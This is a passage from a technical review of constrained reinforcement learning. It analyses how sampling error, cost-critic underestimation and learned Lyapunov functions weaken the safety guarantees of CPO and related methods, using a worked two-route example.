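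Cantelli CPO keeps CPO's linear and quadratic approximations and its line search, but imposes a much stricter constraint. Tangri and Calliess derive it from Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of exceeding a threshold for any distribution with a given mean and variance. To guarantee a probability of at most 2%, their target, the mean cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. On two of their three tasks, every run settled at a point that broke this constraint, typically with the mean five or six standard deviations below the threshold. That margin was still large enough to keep the measured probabilities at 0.2% and 1.1%, because the inequality allows for far worse distributions than the ones that occurred. The agents also earned less than half of CPO's reward on both tasks.

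A designer can set a tighter constraint by assuming a shape for the distribution of total cost, but the assumption can fail. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) limit the average cost of the worst episodes, treat total cost as Gaussian and otherwise follow CPO's linearized update. They report that their method met its constraints in all experiments. In Tangri and Calliess's runs, however, a Gaussian would have underestimated the probability of exceeding the threshold by a factor of up to two million.

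*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) replaces the trust region solver with ordinary gradient steps. It learns its weight on cost gradually and ends a round of updates if the KL divergence grows too large. When the policy exceeds the cost limit, CSPO adds a corrective step, which is longer where the cost surface is flatter.

| Method | What it removes or changes | What it keeps from CPO |
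|---|---|---|
| PCPO | No line search or separate cost-reducing step | Sampled estimates, linearized constraint, quadratic KL term, conjugate gradients |
| C-TRPO | Cost enters the distance measure instead of a separate constraint | Sampled estimates, quadratic approximation, conjugate gradients, line search, cost-reducing step |
| Cantelli CPO | Stricter constraint based on mean and variance | Sampled estimates, linearized constraints, quadratic KL term, line search, cost-reducing steps |
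| CSPO | No matrix H, conjugate gradients or line search; the price on cost is learned | Sampled estimates, surrogate cost from the old policy's data |

All four methods keep the sampled costs and estimated advantages, so none of them removes the error that a trust region can't control.

Belouadah and colleagues also ran CPO, PCPO and C-TRPO on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a later benchmark of the same kind, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. Over the last 100 rounds, CPO's typical cost exceeded the limit on at least four tasks, reaching 33.3 on one in which a simulated car must press buttons. C-TRPO's exceeded it on three navigation tasks and was higher than CPO's on each. In contrast, Milosevic and colleagues had found that across eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, C-TRPO's final policies were within the limit overall and CPO's were not. PCPO's results also vary between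 studies. Yang and colleagues reported about 15% more reward than earlier methods on their four tasks, but in the 2026 runs PCPO earned little more than half of CPO's reward on the ant task, at nearly the same cost.

CSPO was within the limit on all nine tasks. Its theory is weaker than CPO's for individual updates. A sufficiently small step reduces the violation only if the violation is already above a certain threshold, and no result bounds how large a violation can become. The comparison may favour CSPO somewhat, since Belouadah and colleagues ran it themselves and chose different correction strengths for locomotion and navigation.

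## How much error comes from estimating costs by sampling?

A policy's cost return is an average over every possible episode, but the program estimates it from only a batch of them. When the batch is small, the estimate can change substantially from one batch to another, an error called variance. When a value network supplies part of the estimate, the network's inaccuracy can also add bias, which averaging over more episodes doesn't remove.

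### From a batch of episodes to an estimate

To estimate the cost return, the program adds up the discounted costs in each episode and averages the totals over N episodes. The typical error of this average is the standard deviation of the totals divided by √N. On the two routes, the best policy fails in 3% of episodes. With 100 episodes, the typical error is √(0.03 × 0.97/100), or about 0.017, which is more than half the limit. Halving the error takes four times as many episodes.

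The cost advantage is harder to estimate because it concerns one action in one state, and in a continuous task the agent may never visit the same state twice. The program can add up the observed costs after the action and subtract the value network's prediction for the state. Errors in that prediction don't bias the cost gradient, because the program subtracts the same number whichever action the agent takes. But the estimate is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the episode. The program can instead look one step ahead and compute c + γV(s′) − V(s), with both values from the network. This estimate is less noisy but more affected by the network's errors.

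Generalized advantage estimation has a setting, λ, that is 1 to use observed costs and 0 to use the one-step formula. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) bounds the resulting bias in terms of λ and the network's error for proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used training method without cost limits.

Suppose a trip on route A again includes a choice between fast and slow driving and fails with probability 0.10, but the network predicts 0.05 once the agent is on the route. With λ = 0, the estimated cost of choosing A is 0.05, however many trips the program records. With λ = 1, the estimate averages 0.10, although each trip contributes either 0 or 1. With λ = 0.5, the average is 0.075. The estimate depends more on the network in longer episodes. At λ = 0.95, a cost that occurs 50 steps after an action directly contributes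 only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of its discounted value, and the rest has to come from the network's predictions.

*Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) explains why such errors do more harm in costs than in rewards. A reward estimate can be far off and still be useful if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the program has to compare a cost estimate with a fixed limit. In the example of the two routes, doubling both reward estimates changes nothing. But if the program estimates that route A fails with probability 0.05, the limit seems to allow p = 0.6, and the true probability of failure is then 0.06, twice the limit.

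### Why rare failures are the hard case

A batch of 100 episodes may not show that this policy exceeds the limit. The policy fails six times per batch on average, but it passes the test if it fails three times or fewer, which happens in about 14% of batches. The same test also rejects a policy exactly at the limit 35% of the time.

Hoeffding's inequality shows how many episodes would be enough. If each episode costs between 0 and 1, the probability that the average of N independent episodes falls short of the true value by t or more is at most exp(−2Nt²). To exclude an underestimate of 0.01 with 95% confidence, the program needs

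N = ln(20)/(2 × 0.01²) ≈ 15,000 episodes

This figure is pessimistic because the inequality allows for costs that vary much more than rare failures do. A Chernoff bound accounts for the low failure rate, but it still requires about 2,100 episodes, 21 times the batch, to ensure that a policy with a true failure rate of 0.04 has a measured rate of 0.03 or less at most 5% of the time.

Longer episodes require more samples, because the total cost has a wider range. If an episode has 1,000 steps that each cost 0 or 1, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 240,000 episodes to rule out underestimating the total cost by 2.5, a tenth of the usual benchmark limit of 25. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, trained their agents for 10 million steps, which is only 10,000 episodes of that length.

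A per-iterate guarantee must also hold for all K updates at once. The simplest way to ensure this is to divide the permitted 5% chance of error equally among them, giving each update 0.05/K. With K = 1,000, Hoeffding's inequality then requires about 49,500 episodes per update, or roughly 50 million in total. Dividing the allowance multiplies the number per update by only 3.3, because that number depends logarithmically on the allowance. Most of the total comes from collecting new episodes after every policy change.

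Sampling error is a bigger problem when the cost limit is lower. Tangri and Calliess analyse relative variance, which is the variance of an estimate divided by the square of the true value. For a failure probability p estimated from N episodes, relative variance scales as 1/(pN). Keeping the typical error to a tenth of the true value takes about 3,200 episodes when p = 0.03 and about 330,000 when p = 0.0003.

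The gradient of the failure probability has the same problem. If the limit were 0.003 and a policy failed at twice that rate, more than half of all batches of 100 episodes would contain no failures. A program that relied only on observed costs would estimate both the cost and its gradient as zero from such a batch, so it would have no information about which actions to avoid.

Tangri and Calliess also measured the effect on a small grid world with icy tiles, over 30 training runs. The relative variance of CPO's constraint and gradient rose as they lowered the permitted probability of failure, even though a value network helped with the gradient. Because Cantelli CPO uses the mean and variance of total cost, its noise depends on how often an episode has any cost, not on how often the cost exceeds the threshold. That helps with a robot that drains its battery at every step, but it wouldn't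 help on the two routes, where failure is the only cost.

A driving experiment by Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, illustrates the size of the sampling error in a more realistic task. A simulated car incurs a cost of 10 if it collides, leaves the road or seriously breaks a traffic rule, and the cost limit is 0.01. Without discounting, the limit permits one such event in 1,000 drives. They tested each trained policy on 2,000 drives. A policy with twice the permitted rate would still have two events or fewer, and so appear to meet the limit, in about 24% of such tests. Their own method exceeded the limit by too much for this error to matter, with 14 events at an intersection, 21 at a T-junction and 103 when overtaking.

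### Choosing the lowest estimate

The figures above apply to a policy chosen before the data was collected. Training instead searches for policies that do well on the estimates, so it favours those whose cost it has underestimated.

Suppose route A has five lanes, each with a true failure probability of 0.10, and the agent has tried each lane 20 times. Each estimate is correct on average, but the chance that at least one lane shows no failures is 48%, and the lowest of the five estimates averages about 0.03. If a program always picks the lane with the lowest estimate, the estimated failure rate will therefore be at the limit on average, while the agent actually fails at more than three times the permitted rate. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists several names for this effect, including the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse.

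CPO's line search doesn't correct this sampling error, because it reuses the same trips. A lane with no recorded failures still has none when the line search checks it. The programmer could reserve half of the batch for the check, but the gradient would then be noisier. The trust region does limit how far one lucky batch can move the policy, and the next batch is unlikely to make the same lane look safer than it is.

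Choosing a final policy has the same problem. Suppose an engineer saves ten copies of the network, called checkpoints, at different points in training, and each has a 0.06 probability of failing in an episode. The engineer tests each checkpoint on 100 new episodes and deploys the one with the fewest failures. The chance that at least one passes with three failures or fewer is 79%, compared with 14% for a single checkpoint, and the lowest count averages 2.7. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomized experiments, defines the winner's curse of a selected option as the gap between its estimate and its true mean. Here the gap is about 0.033, which is larger than the limit.

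Running another 100 episodes on only the chosen checkpoint would bring the chance of a false pass back to 14%, but only if the engineer accepts the result. Moving on to the next checkpoint after each failed test would reintroduce the selection effect.

New data removes the part of the error that comes from noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) shows that using separate data to choose and evaluate a policy does not remove the bias when the predictive model is itself biased. Likewise, a cost critic that underestimates the danger of route A will usually do so on new trips too. The final test therefore has to count actual failures rather than rely on the critic's predictions.

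### Measurements of gradient and value error

*A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) reports the classic measurements, made on simulated walking robots trained with PPO and trust region policy optimization, the method that CPO extends. These tasks had no cost limits, so the results concern reward.

They first approximated the true gradient for the humanoid robot, using ten million state-action pairs from the same policy. Then they measured its cosine similarity to estimates from about 2,000 pairs, the usual number for one update at the time. Cosine similarity is 1 when two gradients point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and negative when they point in partly opposite directions. The typical estimates matched the true gradient poorly, sometimes with zero or negative similarity. The match got worse as training went on and was worse on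 harder tasks.

Two thousand pairs also contain less information than 2,000 independent samples would, because steps within one episode depend on each other. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the batch holds only about two episodes.

The value networks fitted their training targets well, including on new data, but those targets came partly from the networks' own earlier predictions. Ilyas and colleagues found that the predictions differed from the true values by about 50% on average. This is a relative error that doesn't show whether the predictions were too high or too low. An error of that size in the cost of route A, in the unsafe direction, produced the policy with a failure probability of 0.06.

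Despite these errors, the agents kept improving. Removing the value network's predictions cut the reward by almost a factor of ten, so even an inaccurate network was useful. But an agent can learn to earn more reward as long as its steps help on average, whereas a per-iterate cost limit has to hold after every step. If CPO's cost gradient were as poor as these reward gradients, a step meant to reduce cost could increase it.

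Ilyas and colleagues also found the surrogate objective unreliable. It matched the true reward fairly well early in training, but later they often found steps that raised the surrogate and lowered the reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, the surrogate became much more accurate for trust region policy optimization (TRPO), though not consistently for PPO. Much of the mismatch in TRPO therefore came from sampling rather than from the surrogate itself.

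### Measurements of cost-critic error

More recent studies have measured the error in cost directly and mostly found underestimates. Wu and colleagues tested an off-policy penalty method, which reuses data from earlier policies. On two tasks, they compared its cost critic's estimates with the average cost of 100 new episodes. The critic severely underestimated the cost, and the agent complied poorly with the limit.

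Gao and colleagues compared the cost critics of CPO and a Lagrangian method with a more precise reference, the average cost over 1,000 episodes under the current policy. Both critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost during training in several environments. CPO collects new data for every update, so old data can't be the only cause.

Both groups attribute the underestimate to the selection effect. When a policy exceeds its limit, the update shifts it towards actions with low estimated cost, and so favours those whose cost the critic underestimates. If the critic then learns from its own predictions, the error spreads to earlier states. This explanation best fits methods that minimize over a critic's action values. In CPO, a critic that lags behind the policy could produce the same pattern, because a critic trained on earlier, safer behaviour will predict too little cost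 once the agent takes more risks. The measurements clearly show the underestimate but don't separate these two causes.

Li, Kooij and Spaan found the same bias on navigation tasks with sparse costs. Early in training, the critics underestimated cost and the agents broke the limit. The timing alone doesn't show that the bias caused the violations, since a barely trained agent might break the limit anyway. But changing how the agents explored made almost no difference on these tasks, and the researchers concluded that underestimated cost was the main bottleneck.

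Critics that classify single actions as safe or unsafe make similar mistakes. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) reports that its critic labelled a non-negligible share of unsafe actions as safe. The share could not be calculated for two tasks because the agent committed no violations during the test.

Several remedies raise the cost estimate. Wu and colleagues train several cost networks from different initial weights and use the mean of their predictions plus a multiple of the standard deviation. This reduced violations, but the method relies on the networks disagreeing where they are wrong. Li, Kooij and Spaan, who combine several critics in a different way, warn that their critics may be too similar in unfamiliar situations for disagreement to indicate error reliably.

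Gao and colleagues store the unsafe states the agent has visited and add an extra cost to states that resemble them. In their tests, the critic's error moved close to zero and violations fell. Adding a fixed amount to the cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the reward, and adding 5 led to more violations than adding 3.

They also prove a version of Proposition 2 in which the expected extra cost lowers the bound, but this version still assumes that the advantages are exact. A separate theorem guarantees that the cost estimates converge to the correct values only if the problem is finite, a table replaces the network, and every state-action pair is visited infinitely often.

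## What is left of the Lyapunov guarantee when the Lyapunov function is learned?

Cost-critic errors matter especially for Lyapunov-based methods, because these methods use a critic to decide which actions the agent may take in each state. In control theory, a Lyapunov function is a quantity, such as energy, that a stable system keeps losing. Engineers can prove how the system behaves in the long run by showing that every step loses energy. In 2018, Chow and colleagues applied this idea to cost. Their function L(s) caps the cost that the agent may still incur from state s, and a policy that satisfies a simple condition on L at every state also meets the limit on its total expected cost. The proof is exact if L can be calculated, but the deep versions estimate L with neural networks.

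### One condition for each state

The construction needs a baseline policy π_B that already meets the limit, for example the policy with the lowest possible cost. Chow and colleagues assume that every episode ends within T steps, that there is no discounting, and that the cost c(s) depends only on the state. A function L qualifies as a Lyapunov function if it is never negative, equals zero once the episode has ended, is at most d at the starting state s₀, and satisfies

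c(s) + E[L(s′)] ≤ L(s)

at every state s, where s′ is the next state under the baseline. The baseline's own expected future cost is one such function, because it satisfies the condition with equality.

The agent may then switch to any new policy π that satisfies the same condition, with s′ now the next state under π. Applying the condition one step at a time gives

L(s₀) ≥ c(s₀) + E[L(s₁)] ≥ c(s₀) + E[c(s₁)] + E[L(s₂)] ≥ …

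L is zero at the end of the episode, so the right side becomes the full cost return of π. Therefore J_C(π) ≤ L(s₀) ≤ d.

This argument works however far π is from the baseline. It needs no trust region and has no error term like the one in Proposition 2, the theorem behind CPO. The conditions are linear in the action probabilities, so solving a small linear program at each state gives the best permitted policy.

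### Spending the unused budget

If L is the baseline's expected future cost, the new policy can't have a higher expected cost than the baseline, even when the baseline is well below the limit. Chow and colleagues therefore divide the baseline's unused budget, d − J_C(π_B), among the states by adding an auxiliary cost ε(s) ≥ 0 to each. L(s) becomes the baseline's expected future sum of c and ε, and L(s₀) stays within the limit as long as the expected total of the auxiliary costs is at most the unused budget.

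In the two-route example, suppose the baseline takes route A with probability 0.25. Its cost return is 0.025, which leaves 0.005 of the budget unused. If all of that is allocated to the single decision, L(s₀) is 0.03 and the condition is 0.10p ≤ 0.03, where p is the new probability of taking route A. The agent can then move to the optimal policy, p = 0.3, in one update.

The benefit over CPO appears when the agent makes two decisions. Suppose that on route A the agent again chooses between driving slowly, which never fails, and driving fast, which fails half the time. The baseline takes route A with probability 0.2 and then drives fast with probability 0.2, so it fails with probability 0.02 and leaves 0.01 of the 0.03 limit unused. It makes 1.2 decisions per trip on average, so an equal share of the unused amount is about 0.0083 per decision. On route A, L is then 0.1083, and the agent may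 drive fast with probability up to 0.217. At the start, the condition is 0.1083p ≤ 0.03, where p is the probability of taking route A, so p may rise to 0.277. A policy that uses both allowances fully fails with probability 0.277 × 0.217 × 0.5 = 0.03, exactly the limit. CPO's surrogate missed the interaction between two such changes, but the Lyapunov condition captures it because the value of L on route A already allows for the extra fast driving when it limits p.

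How the program divides the unused budget affects how much the agent can learn. Chow and colleagues choose the auxiliary costs with the largest sum over all states, hoping to permit the most policies. This puts the whole unused budget on the state that the baseline visits least often. On the two routes, this can stop learning altogether. Since costs depend on states, a failure is a state of its own, and the baseline visits it with probability 0.025. Its auxiliary cost is 0.005/0.025 = 0.2, so L there is 1.2. The condition at the start becomes 0.10 × 1.2 × p ≤ 0.03, or p ≤ 0.25, which is the baseline's own probability. A simpler alternative in the same paper divides the unused budget by the expected number of steps and assigns the result to every state. With that choice, p rises to about 0.2985 in the first update and then approaches 0.3.

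### What safe policy iteration guarantees

Safe policy iteration repeats this construction. In each round it calculates L exactly for the current policy, finds the permitted policy with the best reward at each state, and makes that policy the next baseline. Chow and colleagues prove that if the first policy meets the limit, every later one does too. They also prove that the expected reward never falls, because the current policy is itself permitted and the best permitted policy must be at least as good. The policies also converge if small extra terms are added to make each solution unique. A second algorithm, safe value iteration, also keeps every policy within the limit and converges.

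This per-iterate guarantee is stronger than CPO's because it permits no constraint violation. However, Chow and colleagues state that neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the best policy. The two-route example, where the policy stays at p = 0.25, shows how an algorithm can stop improving before it gets there.

A separate theorem does promise an optimal policy, but only if the baseline is close to an optimal policy π*. It uses the auxiliary cost

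ε*(s) = 2T · c_max · D_TV(s)

where c_max is the largest cost of a single step and D_TV(s) is the total variation distance between π* and the baseline at s. One part of its assumption is that the largest ε*(s) is at most (d − J_C(π_B))/T. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard to check, because nobody knows π* in advance.

The assumption is so strict that it excludes the cases of most interest. On the two routes, T is 2, counting the failure state. A baseline with p = 0.3 − x has an ε* of 4x and leaves 0.1x of the budget unused, so the assumption requires 4x ≤ 0.05x. This holds only at x = 0, where the baseline is already optimal.

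The same thing happens in any CMDP whose optimal policy uses its whole budget. The cost returns of π* and the baseline can differ by at most T/2 times the largest ε*, and the assumption keeps this bound to at most half of the unused budget. So unless the baseline is already optimal, the cost return of π* must be strictly below the limit. Since a CMDP is a linear program, π* would then still be optimal if the limit were removed. The optimality theorem therefore covers only baselines that are already optimal and problems in which the best unconstrained policy is safe. The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this assumption.

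### From exact functions to networks

The safety guarantee requires exact expected costs, known transition probabilities and a condition that holds at every state. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2019) describes the 2018 theory as applying when the CMDP is finite and known. For larger problems, the 2018 paper offers two versions that use deep networks, safe DQN and safe DPI. Safe DQN builds on the deep Q-network, a standard method for training a network to predict the value of each action. Safe DPI is an approximate form of safe policy iteration.

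Both algorithms train one network to predict future cost and another to predict the number of steps left in the episode. They estimate the baseline's unused budget at the starting state and divide it by the predicted number of steps, which gives a single auxiliary cost ε for all states. The estimate of L for a state and action is then the predicted cost plus ε times the predicted number of steps. At states sampled from stored experience, the algorithms calculate the best action probabilities that satisfy the condition. They then train a policy network to imitate those probabilities, a step called distillation. In the 2018 experiments, the program ran ten training steps on batches of 128 samples after each 100-step episode and replaced the baseline every 50 rounds.

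An error in the time network can be as harmful as an error in the cost network. Suppose the limit is 5 and the baseline has a cost return of 3 over 100 steps, so ε should be (5 − 3)/100 = 0.02. If the network predicts half the true number of steps from every state, ε doubles to 0.04. The conditions then allow a cost return of up to 7 for a new policy that also takes 100 steps.

Checking the Lyapunov condition only at sampled states leaves gaps in the proof, because the chain of inequalities requires the condition to hold at every state the new policy can reach. Stored experience may cover nearly all of these states in a small grid, but it can't in a continuous task, where the new policy may reach states that the baseline rarely visited.

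Distillation adds an error of its own. The policy network learns by reducing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If the constrained solution on the two routes is p = 0.3 and the network settles on p = 0.32, the divergence is only about 0.0002, but the cost is 0.032, which is over the limit. The divergence would be almost the same at p = 0.28, which is safe, so the training loss doesn't favour the safe side of the limit.

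Chow and colleagues write that safe DPI "resembles" the exact algorithm, including its safety during training, if the networks' errors are low. They don't say how low, and no theorem in the paper links the size of the errors to the size of a constraint violation.

### How a critic's error becomes a violation

The two-route example shows how an error in the critic can lead to a violation in a single decision. Suppose the baseline takes route A with probability 0.25, and the critic estimates the route's failure probability as 0.08 when it is really 0.10. The condition becomes 0.08p ≤ 0.03, which permits p = 0.375, the same value that an unlucky sample of 100 trips permitted earlier. The true probability of failure is then 0.10 × 0.375 = 0.0375, which exceeds the limit by 0.0075.

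Two errors add up to this excess. The critic estimates the baseline's cost as 0.02 instead of 0.025, so the unused budget looks 0.005 larger than it is. It also underestimates the risk from the additional trips on route A by 0.125 × 0.02 = 0.0025. In the next round, the estimated cost is 0.08 × 0.375 = 0.03, which uses the whole budget, so the program keeps the agent at p = 0.375 until the critic improves.

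In longer episodes, the error can grow at three stages. A critic learns from its Bellman error, the gap between its prediction for one state and the observed cost plus its prediction for the next state. Suppose the first prediction is too low by an average of 0.001 at each state and action. Over 100 steps, the predicted future cost can then be too low by 100 × 0.001 = 0.1.

If the critic's prediction for each action is off by at most e, the Lyapunov condition at each state can be off by up to 2e · D_TV, where D_TV is the total variation distance between the new policy and the baseline at that state. With e = 0.1 and D_TV = 0.05, that is 0.01. An error that is the same for every action cancels out, because the condition compares actions with each other. The error is largest when the critic underestimates the cost of actions the new policy takes more often than the baseline and overestimates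 the cost of those it takes less often.

The last stage is the sum over the episode. If the condition is wrong by up to η at every state, each line in the chain of inequalities can add another η, so

J_C(π) ≤ L(s₀) + η · E[number of steps]

With η = 0.01 and 100 steps, the excess can reach 1, and the error in the estimated budget adds another 0.1. A Bellman error of 0.001 per step can therefore raise the cost return by about 1.1. Part of this worst case grows with the square of the episode length, as CPO's bound does. The result is the same with γ = 0.99, because the discounted sums are then equivalent to up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

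Most critics will cause less damage than this, since errors in different states partly cancel. But cancellation is less likely because the policy tends to choose actions whose costs the critic underestimates. The underestimates that Gao and colleagues measured in CPO's critic could also arise here.

### The grid-world experiments

Chow and colleagues tested the exact and deep versions on a 25 × 25 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. A move goes in a random direction with probability 0.05. Each step on an obstacle adds 1 to the constraint cost. The standard limit is 5, so the agent may step on obstacles at most five times per episode on average. They averaged the results over 20 trials.

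In the exact tests, the algorithms had the transition probabilities and started from the policy with the lowest cost. As obstacles increased from none to half of the grid, safe policy iteration stayed within the cost limit and earned good rewards. Safe value iteration also stayed within the limit, but numerical problems lowered its rewards on crowded grids. Two older approaches that replace the limit with stricter conditions were safe too, but barely improved on the baseline. A Lagrangian method usually came close to the best reward but broke the limit as obstacles became denser.

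The exact method was also reasonably fast. On a 60 × 60 grid, the policy updates in safe policy iteration took about 25 minutes in total, with 60 rounds of about 25 seconds each. The standard linear program for the whole CMDP took more than two and a half hours, although it finds an optimal policy.

In the deep versions, the agents didn't know the transition probabilities. They saw either their own position or an image of the whole grid, and the cost limit was 1 or 5. To make the tasks harder, Chow and colleagues started from a randomized baseline policy. The proof's first premise is that the baseline stays within the limit, which a random policy may not do. If it exceeds the limit, the unused budget is negative, and the conditions require the agent to reduce its expected future cost at every state, which is impossible in a state where the baseline already acts as safely as it can.

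Chow and colleagues report that once an agent had found a safe policy, all its later policies were safe. The Lagrangian agents often earned less reward and were more likely to exceed the limit during training. These results suggest that the learned conditions work well in a small grid even without a safe start. They don't test the guarantee, which covers every policy from the first one on.

### Projecting the weights or the action

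Robots need continuous actions, such as the force on each joint, and the 2018 algorithms don't extend to these easily. In 2019, Chow and colleagues adapted the method in two ways, both of which work with PPO and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). DDPG can reuse data from earlier policies. They claim in the abstract that every policy update nearly satisfies the constraints, but add in the introduction that this ignores function approximation errors.

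The θ-projection version adjusts the network's weights and, like CPO, replaces each condition with a linear approximation around the current weights. A continuous task has infinitely many conditions, one per state. Chow and colleagues averaged them over sampled states because they considered trying to satisfy the worst one numerically unstable. If the auxiliary cost is the same in every state, this average is identical to CPO's linearized cost constraint, and they describe CPO without its line search as a special case of their method.

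The safety proof requires the condition to hold at each state separately, and averaging removes that requirement. In the example with a choice of fast or slow driving, the baseline takes route A with probability 0.2 and drives fast with probability 0.2. The averaged condition permits a policy that raises both probabilities to 0.25. This policy fails with probability 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.031, which is above the limit. The separate conditions rule it out, because they allow fast driving with a probability of at most 0.217. Under θ-projection, a policy can add too much risk at one state and still satisfy the averaged condition if it adds less than the allowed amount at other states.

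The version called a-projection keeps a separate condition for each state. It adds a final layer to the policy network, which Chow and colleagues call a safety layer. When the network proposes an action a₀, the layer replaces it with the closest action a that satisfies

(a − a_B) · g ≤ ε

Here a_B is the baseline's action in that state and g is the slope of the estimated L with respect to the action. With one constraint, the solution is a simple formula. If a₀ violates the condition, the layer subtracts just enough of g to bring it to the boundary. (The paper prints a plus sign in this formula, which would push the action further over the boundary.)

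Here the linear approximation is in the action instead of the weights, and it is accurate only near the baseline's action. Suppose the expected future cost of driving at speed v is 0.01v², the baseline drives at v = 1, and ε is 0.02. The slope at v = 1 is 0.02, so the layer permits v = 2. The true increase in cost is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, which is 1.5 times the allowed 0.02. The layer also puts no limit on changes at right angles to g. Since g comes from the critic, an error in the critic can shift or tilt the boundary.

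Chow and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that function approximation can lead to a bad step from which the algorithm can't recover on its own. They add a safeguard update that solely reduces cost whenever the policy is above the limit. They also suggest leaving a margin by replacing the limit d with d(1 − δ). In the two-route example, δ = 0.2 lowers the limit from 0.03 to 0.024. The critic that puts route A's failure probability at 0.08 would then permit p = 0.3, and the true cost would be exactly 0.03, the original limit. But this δ works only because it matches the critic's 20% error, and in practice nobody knows the error in advance.

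### Experiments with simulated and real robots

Chow and colleagues tested the 2019 methods on four simulated tasks, with ten training runs per setting. In one task, a two-legged robot earns reward for running but incurs a cost of 1 for every step above a speed limit. Each episode lasts 200 steps and the cost limit is 50, so the robot may break the speed limit in a quarter of the steps. Another task is Point-Gather, the eight-bomb task from the CPO paper. Its cost limit was 4 for the DDPG methods and 2 for the PPO methods, compared with 0.1 in the 2017 experiments. These higher limits are much easier to meet and make small errors in the critic less important.

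The Lyapunov-based methods quickly brought their costs below the limits and kept them there, while the costs of the Lagrangian methods tended to move back and forth across them. This is good in practice but weaker than the theorem for safe policy iteration, which allows no settling period. The a-projection often learned faster than the θ-projection and had fewer violations. Agents usually learned faster with DDPG but controlled cost more tightly with PPO. Chow and colleagues attribute DDPG's looser control to the mismatch between old data and the current policy.

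The comparison has two limitations. Chow and colleagues replaced the original CPO with the PPO form of their own θ-projection, which has no line search, so the results don't show how CPO itself would have performed. They also searched over many settings for each method, including whether to use the safeguard update, and reported the best according to reward and constraint satisfaction. This is reasonable in simulation, but on a real robot, violations during the search would also count, and a method that is safe only with the right settings would be unsafe during that search.

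The Lyapunov-based methods did less well on a harder test, in which a simulated wheeled robot with a noisy laser scanner had to reach a goal 5 to 10 metres away while limiting the total impact of its collisions. Over 50 runs, they reached the goal within the collision limit more often than the other methods, but the average total impact for every method settled above the limit. Chow and colleagues blame function approximation error, randomness in the task and a limit that may have been too strict. If no policy could meet the limit, the method's first premise was false, because no feasible baseline existed. Otherwise, the Lyapunov conditions failed to keep the agent within the limit.

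An a-projection policy then controlled a real Fetch robot in an office. The robot completed five repetitions of 12 trips, 500 metres in total, through narrow corridors and past people. It reliably avoided fixed and moving obstacles, and sometimes stopped when it could not find a clear path. This shows that a policy whose average cost exceeded the limit in simulation can still behave well. But sixty trips are too few to establish a low failure rate. Even with no collisions, they would rule out only collision probabilities above about 5% per trip, at 95% confidence.

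### Estimating the critic's uncertainty

Some later methods are designed to detect when their networks may be wrong. In *Lyapunov-based uncertainty-aware safe reinforcement learning*, Jeddi, Dehghani and Shafieezadeh (2021) add a separate warning system to safe DQN. They argue that safe DQN needs a feasible baseline to stay safe during training, and that in many real tasks none is available.

The warning system is a group of networks that predict the probability of breaking the constraint over the next few steps. Each network trains on a different random resample of the data. Each also makes several predictions with different random units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The mean of all the predictions is the estimated risk, and their spread indicates how uncertain that estimate is. The agent chooses the actions with the lowest weighted sum of estimated risk and uncertainty.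 The agent also has a memory of earlier observations, based on the transformer architecture that language models use.

Jeddi and colleagues tested their method on grids similar to those used in 2018. Safe DQN reached a safe policy only at the end of training, while their agent stayed within the limit from the first episodes. The safe DQN result fits the 2018 report that agents remained safe after finding a safe policy, if finding one took most of the training. It also shows how much the missing baseline matters. With fixed obstacles, the new method had lower costs than safe DQN and two Lagrangian methods at every obstacle density. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the uncertainty estimate from that of the memory.

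The design also relies on the guarantee it is meant to support. Jeddi and colleagues give uncertainty a weight of −2,000 in the sum that the agent minimizes. Taken literally, this makes uncertain actions more attractive, which encourages exploration. They justify this by saying that the safe DQN component guarantees safety during exploration. But their agent has no feasible baseline, and in their tests safe DQN was unsafe for most of its training.

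Even with better-chosen weights, the method, like the cost networks of Wu and colleagues, depends on the networks giving different estimates where they are wrong. If every network in the group estimates route A's failure probability at about 0.08, the spread is small and the agent still settles at p = 0.375.

### Learned Lyapunov functions in recent control research

Much of the newer work comes from control theory, where "Lyapunov-based" usually refers to a different guarantee. Control engineers use Lyapunov functions mainly to prove stability, and barrier functions to prove that a system stays within its constraints. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) defines a system as safe if it never enters an unsafe set of states after starting outside it. This is stricter than keeping an expected cost below a limit. The best policy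 on the two routes fails in 3% of episodes, so it would not count as safe under this definition.

Kushwaha and Biron report that since 2017 the field has moved from methods that use a model of the system to methods that learn from data alone. Since 2022, the most active area has been combining Lyapunov and barrier functions. For Lyapunov methods, they identify the open problem as "certificate validity under function approximation and distribution shift". A certificate is a function, such as L, whose conditions prove a property of the system. Function approximation lets the critic estimate route A's failure probability at 0.08, and distribution shift occurs when a new policy reaches states that are rare in the stored data. The deep versions of 2018 already had both problems.

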